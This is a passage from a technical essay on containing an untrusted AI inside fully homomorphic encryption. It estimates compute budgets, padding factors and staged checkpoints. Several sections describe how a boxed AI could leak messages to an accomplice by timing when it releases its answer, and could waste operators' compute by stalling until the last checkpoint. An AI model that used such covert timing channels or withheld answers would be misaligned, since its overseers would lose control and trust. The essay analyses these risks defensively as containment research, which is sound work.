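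Yang and Liu (2026), in *CipherGenome*, measured the overhead of hiding expert use in a working system. Their model reads DNA sequences and has 15.1 billion parameters, with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. A trusted computer decrypts the data between layers and does the routing, so the system is not a cryptographic box. That computer then sends encrypted tokens to the servers that hold the chosen experts. The servers can still count how many tokens each expert receives. From these counts alone, a simple classifier picked the right organism out of 16 in 54.9% of cases, compared with 6.25% for random guessing.

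Yang and Liu's less demanding remedy pads every expert in a layer to the token count of the busiest one. This took 1.38 times as many slots (places for tokens in the ciphertexts) and raised the time for a 1,024-token input from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds, a factor of 1.2. The classifier's accuracy fell to 8.9%, but it was still 23.3% for inputs of 4,096 tokens, so this padding hides less as the text gets longer. Hiding the counts completely took 2.71 times as many slots.

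These factors are lower than 27, but they don't carry over to a boxed model that generates text. When a model produces one token at a time, each expert receives one token or none, so padding them all to match the busiest means running every expert. The factor of 2.71 is low partly because the model has so few experts. Hiding which two of the eight are chosen should take four times the work, but the measured figure is smaller because Yang and Liu's baseline already rounds each expert's tokens up to blocks of 256.

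### Worst cases and percentiles

The safest budget would cover the longest run that could ever occur, but it can make every run far too slow. *Overcoming the Worst-Case Curse for Cryptographic Constructions*, by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints. Simplex is fast on the problems people meet in practice, but its running time grows exponentially on rare inputs. A circuit that covered those inputs would take exponentially long on ordinary problems too.

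Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed an FHE scheme that runs a program only for as long as each input requires. They call it a proof of concept because it relies on strong and new assumptions. It also reveals the running time, which is harmless for many programs but not for a boxed AI.

A language model stops when it generates a special token that marks the end of its text. It might never generate one, so there may be no worst case to budget for other than filling its context window, the largest amount of text it can handle at once. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that window is 1 million tokens. If a task takes 10,000 tokens on average, a budget that fills the window gives p = 100.

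Operators can instead set the budget at a percentile. A budget at the 99th percentile is long enough for 99% of runs, and the operators accept that the other 1% will fail. To set it, they need to know both the average number of tokens a run needs and how widely that number varies.

### How much token use varies

The best data come from coding agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight language models each attempted 500 real software problems four times. The highest token count among the four runs was on average about twice the lowest, though the largest gap was 30-fold. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 programming tasks ten times on a clean version of the code and ten times on a messy one. Within each group of ten runs, the highest number of tokens read was typically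 about 2.5 times the lowest.

To turn these ratios into a value of p, we have to assume a shape for the distribution. A common choice is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the token count follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, σ, measures how wide the distribution is. In a sample of four from a bell curve, the gap between the largest and smallest values averages 2.06 standard deviations, and in a sample of ten it averages 3.08. So, roughly,

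σ ≈ ln 2 / 2.06 ≈ 0.34 for Bai and colleagues' runs, and

σ ≈ ln 2.5 / 3.08 ≈ 0.30 for Trivedi and Schmitt's.

The two estimates are close, given the different models and tasks. With either estimate, a budget at the 99th percentile gives p ≈ 2.

Some tasks are less predictable. In Trivedi and Schmitt's most variable case, ten runs on the clean code ranged from 1.4 to 10.6 million tokens, and ten on the messy code from 1.8 to 14.3 million. That gives σ ≈ 0.66 and p ≈ 3.7. Both sets of runs were of the same task and both varied widely, which suggests that the task was unusually unpredictable and that the spread was not just chance.

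For a boxed run, p could also be lower than these figures. A coding agent sends its whole conversation back to the model each round, so total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of rounds. A run that uses twice as many tokens may have only 1.4 times as many rounds. A boxed model with an encrypted cache would not have to reprocess the old text, so its work should vary less than total token counts do. If σ were half as large as the estimates above, p would be about 1.4.

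Single chat replies vary more than agent runs. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) measured the lengths of 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. On average, the 99th-percentile reply to a prompt was 10.8 times as long as the median reply. If the lengths were log-normal, σ would be about 1.0 and p about 6. Some of this spread would probably disappear with a precisely worded task, since a loose question might get either a sentence or an essay.

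The same data cast doubt on the log-normal, which fitted the replies acceptably for only 60.3% of prompts. The log-t, which has a heavier tail, fitted 93.1%. The average of a log-t distribution is infinite unless reply length is capped, so under that distribution p would depend on the cap. By contrast, *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that two small models solving mathematics problems produced token counts that closely matched a gamma distribution, which has a thinner tail than the log-normal. For σ = 0.3, switching to a gamma with the same average and spread only changes p from 1.92 to 1.85, but the shape matters much more when the spread is wide.

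A third small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had two separate peaks, perhaps because it sometimes recalled a memorised solution and sometimes worked one out. With such a model, a budget halfway between the peaks uses more compute than one just above the lower peak but lets hardly any more runs finish.

### When the operators don't know the task

A padding factor of 2 makes sense only if the operators have already seen the same AI do the same task several times. Operators who box an AI because it is too dangerous to run any other way have no such record. They have to estimate from other sources, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that the usual ones are poor.

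Human judgment helps a little in predicting token use. Experts had sorted the 500 software problems by how long a professional would need, and agents tended to use more tokens on the harder ones. But 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The agents did no better when Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the code and predict its own token use before starting. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. An operator would also have to run the dangerous AI to get such a prediction, and would have little reason to trust it.

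Testing a weaker, safer model on the task also has limits, because token use varies between models. On the same problems, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 did, a large difference when a single task averages around 4 million. A careful task description has only a modest effect on token use. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), reducing a full specification to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%, which is small next to the other uncertainties.

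Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of the spread when all we know about a task is that somebody gave it to a coding agent. The median turn in the coding agent Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was over 45 minutes at its peak, a ratio of about 60. If turn lengths are log-normal, this means σ ≈ 1.3, and a 99th-percentile budget would have p ≈ 9. This is only a rough guide, because the data measure time rather than tokens and users interrupted some turns.

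If the randomness between runs and the uncertainty about the task are independent, with σ values of 0.3 and 1.3, their combined σ is √(0.3² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.33. Nearly all the padding is therefore due to not knowing how hard the task is. An operator who wants a smaller p should focus on estimating the task's difficulty and can mostly ignore the variation between runs.

### An example with σ = 1.5

Suppose the number of tokens a task needs is log-normal with σ = 1.5, meaning the operators' best guess is within a factor of 4.5 of the true number about two-thirds of the time. That accuracy may be optimistic for an open problem.

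Let z be the number of standard deviations at which the chosen percentile lies on a bell curve, which is 2.33 for the 99th. Relative to the median, the average need is e^(σ²/2) and the budget is e^(zσ). Dividing the budget by the average gives

p = e^(zσ − σ²/2).

With σ = 1.5, the average is 3.1 times the median, the 99th percentile is 33 times the median, and p ≈ 10.6. If the median is 10,000 tokens, the average is 31,000 and the budget is 328,000. At 5.18 minutes per token, the speed ROSETTA reached for Llama-3-8B on one A100, generating the median number of tokens would take 36 days. The full budget would take 3.2 years, and somewhat longer in practice because later tokens are slower. More GPUs would help only up to a point, because the model has to generate its tokens one after another.

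The next table gives p for other widths and percentiles.

| σ | Average ÷ median | p at 90th percentile | p at 95th | p at 99th | p at 99.9th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 33 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 14 | 65 |

When σ is 0.3, an operator can be nearly certain that a run will finish within its step budget for little extra computation, but when σ is 1.5 or 2, each extra nine in the percentile (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) multiplies the computation required by three or more.

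In the 90th-percentile column, p falls from 2.2 to 1.8 as σ rises from 1.5 to 2, even though the budget grows from about 7 to 13 times the median. This happens because a few enormous runs raise the average even faster. A 90th-percentile budget doesn't cover those runs, so a low p can simply reflect their effect on the average. It is safer to look at the budget in tokens as well.

### Counting the runs that fail

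A boxed run that runs out of budget costs exactly as much as one that succeeds. If a fraction q of runs finish in time, the cost per answer is

h × (p / q) × average plaintext cost.

This assumes that every run that finishes gives a correct answer. With σ = 1.5, p / q is 2.5 at the 90th percentile and 10.7 at the 99th. Failures add little to the computation needed per answer at these percentiles, so the difference comes mainly from the budget.

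A more useful measure is the computation needed for each extra answer. Over 100 different tasks, raising the budget from the 90th to the 99th percentile yields nine more answers. It adds 8.4 times the average plaintext computation to each run, so each extra answer takes as much computation as 94 average runs, multiplied by h. Raising the budget again to the 99.9th percentile takes about 2,500 average runs per extra answer. Few answers would be worth that much computation, although the tasks that need the longest runs may also have the most valuable answers.

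The operators could set a short budget and try again when a run fails. This works very well if the length of a run is mostly luck. With σ = 1.5 and a budget at the median, p is 0.32 and half the runs finish, so p / q is 0.65. That is less than the average plaintext run, because an unencrypted run that nobody stops occasionally goes on for a very long time. But if a run fails because the task is harder than expected, another run with the same budget will probably fail too. The coding data suggest that wide spreads come mostly from differences between tasks, so repeating the same budget will often waste computation. The operators cannot tell which case they are in, since the verifier rejects unfinished and wrong answers with the same bit.

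A tighter budget may not cut off many successful runs, though. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents kept viewing and editing the same files. Trivedi and Schmitt cite SWE-Effi, a 2025 benchmark on which failed attempts used four times as many resources as successful ones. Many of the longest runs would therefore have failed with any budget. An operator with data from similar tasks should use the 99th percentile of the successful runs only, which could be much lower than that of all runs.

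### Setting the bound very high

In July 2026, Terrisse, who had earlier named the malign computation problem, suggested a way to avoid having to guess the running time closely. The program is a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can carry out any computation. Several machines update the grid together without learning what is on it. However, they must know the grid's size and how many rounds to run, and they can learn something about the program from both numbers.

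Terrisse's solution is to give the machines upper bounds instead. The operators surround the pattern with unused space and announce far more rounds than the program should need. They design the pattern to copy its answer into a register, a part of the grid that keeps its contents while the rest goes on changing. If the machines run longer than necessary, the answer is still there at the end.

The toy program in the first section protects its answer in the same way, using the finished flag. A language model could write its answer and then fill the rest of the budget with blank tokens. Keeping the answer adds little computation, only one extra selection per step in the toy program, so it makes sense with any budget.

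The high bound adds a lot of computation because the machines have to carry out every round. In the example with σ = 1.5, if the operators set the budget at ten times the 99th percentile, the chance of finishing would rise from 99% to 99.99%, and p from 10.6 to 106. Unused space adds more work, since a grid twice as wide and twice as high has four times as many cells to update in each round. Reserving space for text adds work for language models in a similar way. In AR-HE, each ciphertext reserved for text adds bootstraps even if it stays empty.

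A very high bound is therefore practical only when the plaintext run is very short. A computation that takes a millisecond unencrypted would take about 11 hours with h = 40,000 and p = 1,000, and an operator might accept that to avoid estimating its length. For the 10,000-token task above, a budget of ten times the 99th percentile would lengthen the run from 3.2 years to 32 years.

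## Spending less than the worst case: staged budgets and what they reveal

In the example with σ = 1.5, half the runs would finish within 10,000 tokens, but a fixed budget makes all of them continue to 328,000. Nearly all cryptography that treats programs as circuits has this problem. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2013) call it "a dire fact for many tasks" in *How to Run Turing Machines on Encrypted Data*.

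To use less compute, an operator has to stop some runs earlier than others, so the stopping time reveals information about the AI. This trade-off can be worthwhile. In the same example, adding one early checkpoint shortens the average run by almost three-quarters and leaks about 0.5 bits more information than a fixed budget does.

### Why stopping early always reveals something

Fletcher, van Dijk and Devadas (2012) proved in *Towards an Interpreter for Efficient Encrypted Computation* that ordinary FHE cannot give the machine a test that reveals only whether a program has finished. Whoever controlled a machine with such a test could decrypt anything.

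The toy program from the first section, which looks for the smallest divisor of a number, is enough to show how. It finishes at step two on 15 and at step one on 14. In binary these numbers are 1111 and 1110, so they differ only in the last digit. Suppose an attacker controls the machine and has the test:

1. The attacker runs the program on the encrypted 15 and sees that it finishes at step two.
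2. The attacker encrypts a 1, which anyone can do with the public key, and adds it to the encrypted last digit. Since 1 + 1 counts as 0, the input is now an encryption of 14, and the program finishes at step one. The attacker still doesn't know either number, but does know that flipping this digit changes the running time.
3. The attacker takes any other ciphertext w and adds that to the original last digit instead. If w encrypts 0, the input is still 15 and the run finishes at step two. If w encrypts 1, it finishes at step one.

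The attacker has learned w from the running time and can repeat this for every ciphertext on the machine. The proof's only exception is a program that takes the same time on almost every input, and stopping such a program early would save nothing.

Fletcher and his coauthors therefore have the key holder check whether the program has finished, much as in KVSP's Fibonacci demonstration. If the returned state shows that it hasn't, the user can ask for more steps, which tells the server that the first number was too small. They show that the server must learn at least some estimate of the running time. A cloud customer can decrypt the whole state to check, but someone boxing an AI should decrypt only the flag, because the rest of the state is the AI's unchecked work.

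### The doubling method

Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the worst case is easy to avoid when the parties can keep exchanging messages. They run the program for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and stop at the first stage that produces an answer. For a cryptographic box, the method looks like this:

1. The machine runs the encrypted AI for one unit, which could be one token or a thousand.
2. It saves the encrypted state and runs the verifier under encryption on whatever answer the AI has written.
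3. The key holder decrypts one bit, which is 1 if the AI has finished and its answer passes.
4. If the bit is 1, the operators stop the run and decrypt the answer. If it is 0, the machine continues to 2 units, then 4, then 8, with the same check each time.
5. At a final limit, fixed in advance, the operators stop whatever the bit is.

Checkpoints are the points at which the machine saves the state and the operators decide whether to go on. Their positions are public and don't depend on the AI.

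Suppose the AI needs T units and finishes between two checkpoints, so that 2^(k−1) < T ≤ 2^k. If each stage starts again from the beginning, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' version, the machine runs

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 < 4 × 2^(k−1) < 4T.

If each stage resumes from the saved state, the machine only ever runs up to the last checkpoint it reaches, which is

2^k = 2 × 2^(k−1) < 2T.

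The toy program needs six steps on 49, so it finishes in the stage that ends at step eight. Running through the end of that stage takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 steps if the program restarts at each stage, and 8 if it resumes where it stopped.

These are the worst cases, which occur when the AI finishes just after a checkpoint. If run lengths spread over several doublings, the average is about 2.9 times the true need with restarts and 1.44 times with resumption. Doubling is the best ratio for restarts, because stages that grow by a factor r take at most r²/(r − 1) times the need, which is smallest at r = 2. The limit is 4 for r = 2 and 4.5 for r = 3. With FHE there is little reason to restart rather than resume, since the saved state is just ciphertexts on a disk.

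### How few checkpoints are enough

For a staged run, the padding factor p is the average number of steps the machine runs divided by the average number the task needs. The next table applies this to the same example, where the average is 31,000 tokens and the final limit is the 99th percentile. It assumes that each stage resumes from the saved state and that every finished answer is correct.

| Checkpoints, in tokens | Average tokens run | p | Possible outcomes | Bits revealed, at most |
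| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 328,000 only | 328,000 | 10.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 50,000 and 328,000 | 89,000 | 2.9 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 25,000, 100,000 and 328,000 | 60,000 | 1.9 | 4 | 2 |
| Nine, doubling from 1,280 to 328,000 | 38,000 | 1.2 | 10 | 3.3 |

Most of the saving comes from the first extra checkpoint. About 86% of runs finish by 50,000 tokens, so only the other 14% go on to the limit. At ROSETTA's speed, this cuts the average run from 3.2 years to under 11 months, though runs that pass the checkpoint still take 3.2 years. The earliest stages of doubling save little, since starting at 10,250 tokens instead of 1,280 would raise the average only from 38,000 to 41,000 tokens.

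An operator who is confident of the run length gains much less from a staged budget. With σ = 0.3, a fixed budget at the 99th percentile has p ≈ 1.9, and no schedule could cut that by much more than half.

Wrong answers reduce the saving, because the single bit is 0 for both a wrong answer and an unfinished one. If half of all runs, regardless of length, ended in a wrong answer, those runs would continue to the limit, and the nine-checkpoint schedule would average 183,000 tokens. The operators could instead decrypt two bits, one for "finished" and one for "passed", and stop once an answer is finished, right or wrong. This would bring the average back to 38,000 tokens but raise the number of possible outcomes from 10 to 19, or from 3.3 bits to 4.2.

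### Counting the bits

If the key holder decrypts one bit at each of 20 checkpoints, it may seem that 20 bits get out. But the operators stop at the first 1, so the record is always a row of 0s with at most one 1 at the end. The 1 can come at any of 20 places or not at all, which makes 21 possible outcomes, and

log2(21) ≈ 4.4 bits.

Twenty checkpoints that double from a single token reach 524,288 tokens. A fixed budget already reveals one bit, the verifier's verdict, so this schedule adds at most 3.4 bits. If the operators instead decrypted the flag after every token and stopped as soon as it was set, there would be about half a million possible outcomes, which could reveal up to 19 bits.

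The leak is small because the checkpoints get further apart. In *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*, Fletcher, Ren and colleagues (2014) make a similar calculation for a secure processor, a tamper-resistant chip that decrypts data inside itself. To hide the running time completely, the chip would have to run every program for the same maximum time, which they set at 2^62 cycles, or about 150 years. They consider early stopping a requirement for any practical system. Stopping as soon as the program finishes reveals at most 62 bits. Rounding up to the next multiple of 2^30 cycles, about one second, lowers the limit to 32 bits. If the chip could stop only at powers of two from 2^30 to 2^62 cycles, there would be 33 possible stopping times, which could reveal at most about 5 bits.

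These limits apply only to a single run. The 2014 paper warns that someone who can repeat an experiment N times, learning up to L bits each time, may learn up to L × N bits in total. A hundred boxed tasks, each with a twenty-checkpoint schedule, could leak 440 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit cryptographic key. Repeating the same encrypted run on the same schedule should reveal nothing new, since the AI does the same thing again. Moving the checkpoints would reveal more, because each new set narrows down when the AI finished. Fletcher, Ren and their coauthors prevent repeats by having the chip erase the session key when the user is done, after which only the user can decrypt the data. A box's operators could likewise destroy the secret key after each task and make a new one for the next.

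### An AI that chooses when to finish

In most work on timing, the program leaks by accident. The 2014 paper also considers a malicious program, which can choose which of the user's secrets to leak. An untrusted AI could do the same by solving the problem early, withholding the answer, and releasing it just before the checkpoint that stands for its message. An accomplice who knew what each checkpoint meant and could see when the machine stopped would receive one of 21 messages.

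This matters most when little else leaves the box. Christiano recommended his quarantine for problems with a unique answer, where the AI can't hide a message in the wording and can only give the answer or withhold it, which is one bit. Twenty checkpoints more than quadruple that, to 4.4 bits. If the answer is a long proof that the AI could have written in countless ways, the AI already controls thousands of bits, and three or four more make hardly any difference. So I would use staged budgets freely for proofs and designs, and keep to one or two extra checkpoints when the answer is unique.

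Counting bits also doesn't limit how much an observer can learn by luck. In an example from the 2014 paper, a program has two possible timings, one if three secret bits match a certain pattern and another if they don't. This counts as a one-bit channel, but one time in eight the bits match and the observer learns all three.

An uncooperative AI can also waste money by waiting until the last checkpoint in every run, so that the operators pay for the full 328,000 tokens. The bound of 2T doesn't prevent this, because T is measured to the point where the AI chooses to finish, even if it could have finished earlier. The operators are no worse off than with a fixed budget, but they should not commit to a run that they could afford only at the average price.

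### Bringing the key back

In Christiano's procedure, the operators destroy the AI before anyone uses the secret key. With staged budgets, the key holder decrypts one bit at every checkpoint, while the AI's encrypted state is kept so that it can continue running. An intruder who got into the key holder's computer during the weeks or months of checkpoints could decrypt the AI itself.

Whoever runs the machine could also misuse the checkpoint to decrypt bits the verifier never approved. The protocol of Fletcher, van Dijk and Devadas assumes that the server may snoop but follows instructions. A dishonest server could send the key holder some other ciphertext in place of the flag, perhaps one bit of the AI's output, and learn its value from whether the run continues. The operators could have a second machine repeat the run and compare the ciphertexts, but this would roughly double the computation.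 If there are only one or two extra checkpoints, they could instead supervise each decryption closely.

These decryptions also violate the assumption behind Kanpak and Unat's security proof, since stopping the machine is a visible action. The key holder should at least round the CKKS result to 0 or 1 before anyone else sees it, to hide errors that could reveal the key.

### Stopping for reasons outside the box

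The operators can stop a run at any time without revealing anything about what the AI is doing, provided their reason for stopping is unrelated to it. For example, another group might publish the answer, or the money might run out. The machine's owner learns that the operators stopped, but they would have stopped at the same moment whatever the AI was doing.

Stopping a run once its answer is no longer useful saves computation, but it doesn't show whether the AI has finished, so it cannot replace checkpoints. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that the answer to the 3.2-year run stops being useful. An operator who stops the run when that happens will run the machine for 1.9 years on average, about 40% less. The saving is largest for long runs, which also have the most padding.

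The reason for stopping has to be independent of the AI. If the operators stop one boxed copy because another copy has solved the problem, that other copy has chosen the stopping time. A budget can also leak secret information if someone uses that information to set it. Fletcher, van Dijk and Devadas give the example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two encrypted numbers. The number of steps it needs grows with the size of the smaller number, so a user who asks for just enough steps reveals to the server roughly how large that number is.

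### What timing research offers

Outside cryptographic boxes, programs usually hide their running time by waiting. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends giving each item in a database the same fixed time. If the computation finishes early, the system adds a delay, and if it runs over, the system cuts it off and uses a default answer. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) reports that padding the generation of random noise to a time limit lengthened one private calculation by only 10.5%. Low figures like this don't apply to a box, because a waiting processor can do other work, while an encrypted machine has to spend as much computation on padding as on real work.

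Schedules designed to limit timing leaks can also be used for cryptographic boxes. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a "mitigator" that sits between a system and the outside world and predicts when the next output will come. If the output is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time. If it is late, the mitigator makes a new, longer prediction. An observer learns only which predictions failed. The designer can set any limit on the leak, but a tighter limit makes the system slower. The doubling method is a version in which each prediction is twice the last. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) adds that predictions can use any public information, so box operators could reschedule later checkpoints if, for example, published results suggest the problem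 is harder than they thought.

The 2014 secure processor paper measured what a schedule of this kind saves. The chip hides which memory addresses it uses, but an observer can still see when it uses memory. The safest remedy is to access memory at one constant rate, with dummy accesses when the program needs nothing. Fletcher, Ren and their coauthors instead divided the run into periods, each four times as long as the one before, and let the chip choose one of four rates for each new period. With 16 periods, this reveals at most

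16 × log2(4) = 32 bits,

in addition to the 62 for the stopping time. In simulations of standard benchmark programs, a constant rate used 34% more power for the same speed, or ran 30% slower for the same power. Making the periods grow by a factor of 16 halved the leak to 16 bits and slowed the programs by a further 5%. As with checkpoints, the last few bits bought very little.

These savings are much smaller than the drop from 10.6 to 2.9 in the example, mainly because the chip stops when it finishes a program in either case. Only the rate of memory access varies, whereas a fixed budget in a box pads the entire run.

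*Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi, 2019) starts from the slowdown a user will accept and uses an algorithm to look for the padding that leaks least within that limit. Finding the best fixed rule is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a fast method for large cases, but the paper gives a fast algorithm for a restricted set of rules. With two or three checkpoints, an operator can try all the sensible positions, which is how the 50,000 in the table was found.

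Another approach adds random amounts of padding to achieve differential privacy, a guarantee that what an observer sees would be nearly as likely if any one person's data were missing. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) uses this approach to hide message lengths, and cites work by Ratliff and Vadhan that adds random delays to hide one contribution's effect on the running time. Both methods can only add length or time, since nobody can send a result before it exists.

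Random delays work well when one person has little effect on the total, but in a box the AI controls the entire running time. To blur the difference between finishing at 1,000 tokens and finishing at 328,000, a typical delay would have to be at least as long as that difference, and the machine would have to keep computing throughout it. Running every task to the limit would take less computation and hide the difference completely.

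### Letting the machine find the end by itself

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof-of-concept scheme uses functional encryption so that no one has to return at each checkpoint. In functional encryption, someone who holds the key for a function f and an encryption of x can compute f(x) but learns nothing else about x. The operators prepare one key for each stage of the doubling method, so twenty keys cover about a million steps. The key for stage i runs the program for 2^i steps and gives either the result or a symbol meaning "not finished". The machine tries the keys in order and stops at the first one that gives a result.

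They turn this into an FHE scheme, in which the result stays encrypted, by encrypting the program and its input together as one token. If the machine's owner could run other programs on the same encrypted input, the owner could write one that stops at once if the first bit is 0 and keeps running if it is 1. The running time would reveal that bit, and similar programs would reveal the rest. Binding the program to the input prevents this and also blocks the attack on w described earlier.

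An earlier scheme from the same group, in *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption*, relies on learning with errors, a lattice problem that also underlies most FHE. But it works only for a limited class of programs with shallow circuits (those with few operations in sequence), and it needs a preparation phase as long as the worst case. A language model that generates hundreds of thousands of tokens one after another needs a very deep circuit.

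To remove these limits, Goldwasser and colleagues needed a stronger tool, witness encryption, which locks a message with a puzzle. Anyone who has a solution can open the message, and if the puzzle has no solution, nobody can. In their scheme, the puzzle is to prove that a program signed by the operators outputs 1 on a certain input. The proof is a SNARK, a kind of proof that stays short however long the program ran, so the puzzle doesn't grow with the worst-case running time.

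This puzzle always has a solution, because for any program, some string of digits would pass as the operators' signature, even if they never signed the program and nobody could find the string. The ordinary guarantee covers only unsolvable puzzles, so it gives no protection here. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the encryption is extractable, meaning that a solution can be extracted from anyone who can open the message. An attacker who opened it without permission would then have forged a signature, which the signature scheme rules out.

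The published version of the paper proves the new assumption secure against attackers who use only the standard operations of the underlying mathematical groups. Later the same year, Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013), in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption with Auxiliary Input*, gave a reason to doubt it. They show that if one particular program can be scrambled well enough to hide one particular piece of information, then extractable witness encryption cannot exist in the general form that Goldwasser and colleagues define, in which the attacker may hold any extra information. Nobody knew how to break the existing scrambling methods for this program. The result is conditional, and a weaker definition might survive, but it makes the assumption a poor foundation for containing a dangerous AI.

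Even if the assumption is sound, the scheme would do little to improve a box. The machine's owner still learns which stage the AI finished in, so the AI can send the same messages as it could with ordinary checkpoints. The operators' only gain is avoiding some decryptions, and for that they need a much more complicated kind of encryption with an unknown overhead h. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for RAMs*, Hamlin, Holmgren and colleagues (2019) study encrypted programs that read from large memories, and they still aim for a running time close to the worst case.

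The final table compares the methods on the same example, with a limit of 328,000 tokens. Checking after every token gives a p below 1 because the limit cuts off the longest 1% of runs, which account for a fifth of the average need.

| Method | p | Bits revealed, at most | Assumptions beyond secure FHE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed budget | 10.6 | 1 | None |
| Fixed budget, with stops for outside reasons | Up to 10.6 | 1 | The reasons don't depend on the AI |
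| One early checkpoint, resumed | 2.9 | 1.6 | The key stays safe through two checks, and the machine sends the right ciphertexts |
| Nine doubling checkpoints, resumed | 1.2 | 3.3 | The same, for up to nine checks |
| Nine doubling checkpoints, restarted | 2.4 | 3.3 | The same, for up to nine checks |
| Check after every token | 0.9 | 18.3 | The same, for up to 328,000 checks |
| Random delays long enough to hide the AI's choice | Above 10.6 | Depends on the noise | The AI cannot predict or influence the noise |
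| Non-interactive scheme of Goldwasser and colleagues, nine stages | 2.4 in program steps, with unknown h | 3.3 | Extractable witness encryption and SNARKs |

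## Deciding whether open-ended research fits in a fixed budget

Research can be open-ended because nobody knows how long it will take, or because the researcher has to keep looking things up, running experiments and asking people questions. A cryptographic box can handle work of unknown length, with an overhead we can estimate. Research that keeps needing outside information mostly doesn't fit, unless the operators can put what the AI needs into the box before the run starts.

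### When nobody knows how long the work will take

An unsolved problem has no worst case to budget for. Solving it might take a thousand tokens or a billion, and some conjectures have no proof at all. Any budget the operators choose may be too small, and a very large one makes every run too expensive. By this argument, research can't be done at all on a fixed budget.

Open-ended research can fit in a fixed budget because the budget only sets when the machine next stops. The machine can resume later from the saved state, and operators who double the budget each time they extend it never have to estimate how long the whole project will take.

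The operators of a box do have to decide whether to extend the budget, though. They know only that no verified answer has appeared, whereas someone funding ordinary research for another year can read a progress report. In the earlier example, task lengths are log-normal with a median of 10,000 tokens and σ = 1.5. If the AI hasn't finished by 10,000 tokens, it has a 36% chance of finishing in the next 10,000. If it hasn't finished by 100,000, it has a 12% chance of finishing in the next 10,000, which take at least as much computation as 10,000 tokens earlier in the run.

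A language model also runs out of context. To keep going past that point, the program needs a routine for summarizing or discarding old text, and the operators have to write it before the run.

### What it costs not to know the running time

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) worked out how much time this takes for Las Vegas algorithms, which always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time. We can stop an unlucky run and start again with new random choices. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) illustrates this with a program that has a 1 in 100 chance of finishing within a second. If we restart it every second, it takes 100 seconds on average, even if the unlucky runs would never have ended.

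When we know how the running times are distributed, the best plan is to use the same cutoff every time. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) restates the result in terms of quantiles. If a fraction q of runs finish within Q(q) steps, we need 1/q runs on average, so the total is about

Q(q) / q,

and we choose the q that makes this smallest. In a box the formula is exact, because a run that finishes early still continues to the cutoff.

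For the log-normal example, the best cutoff is about 2,300 tokens. Only 17% of runs finish by then, but repeating runs until one finishes takes about 14,000 tokens on average, compared with 31,000 for a single run with no cutoff. The operators don't need to check after each run. Twenty-six runs of 2,300 tokens, or 61,000 tokens in total, have a 99% chance of producing at least one answer, while a single run needs a budget of 328,000 tokens for the same chance. At ROSETTA's speed, 26 GPUs working in parallel would finish the short runs in a little over eight days, compared with 3.2 years for the single run.

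Repeating a short budget produces these savings only if the length of a run depends on chance. Coding runs of the same task typically vary with a σ of about 0.3, and at that spread restarting saves little or nothing.

Operators who don't know the distribution can use a universal schedule, also due to Luby and his coauthors. The run lengths are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The schedule divides its time equally among the possible cutoffs. Its first 127 runs include 64 of length 1, 32 of length 2, and so on up to one of length 64, so each length gets 64 of the 448 units of time. The schedule is slower than using the best cutoff from the start, by a factor of roughly the number of lengths it has to cover, which grows with the logarithm of the time needed. If the best schedule takes time L on average, the universal one takes on the order of L × log L, and no fixed schedule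 can avoid a slowdown of this order on every program. For the program with a 1 in 100 chance of finishing within a second, the universal schedule takes about 315 seconds on average, about three times as long as if the cutoff were known.

Restarting runs on a schedule suits a box quite well, since the schedule is public and the machine can follow it without the secret key. At each restart, the machine goes back to the original encrypted state and uses new random numbers. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* also covers schedules that pause and resume runs. An operator who can't tell bad luck from a hard problem could use such a schedule to keep a long attempt going while starting short ones alongside it.

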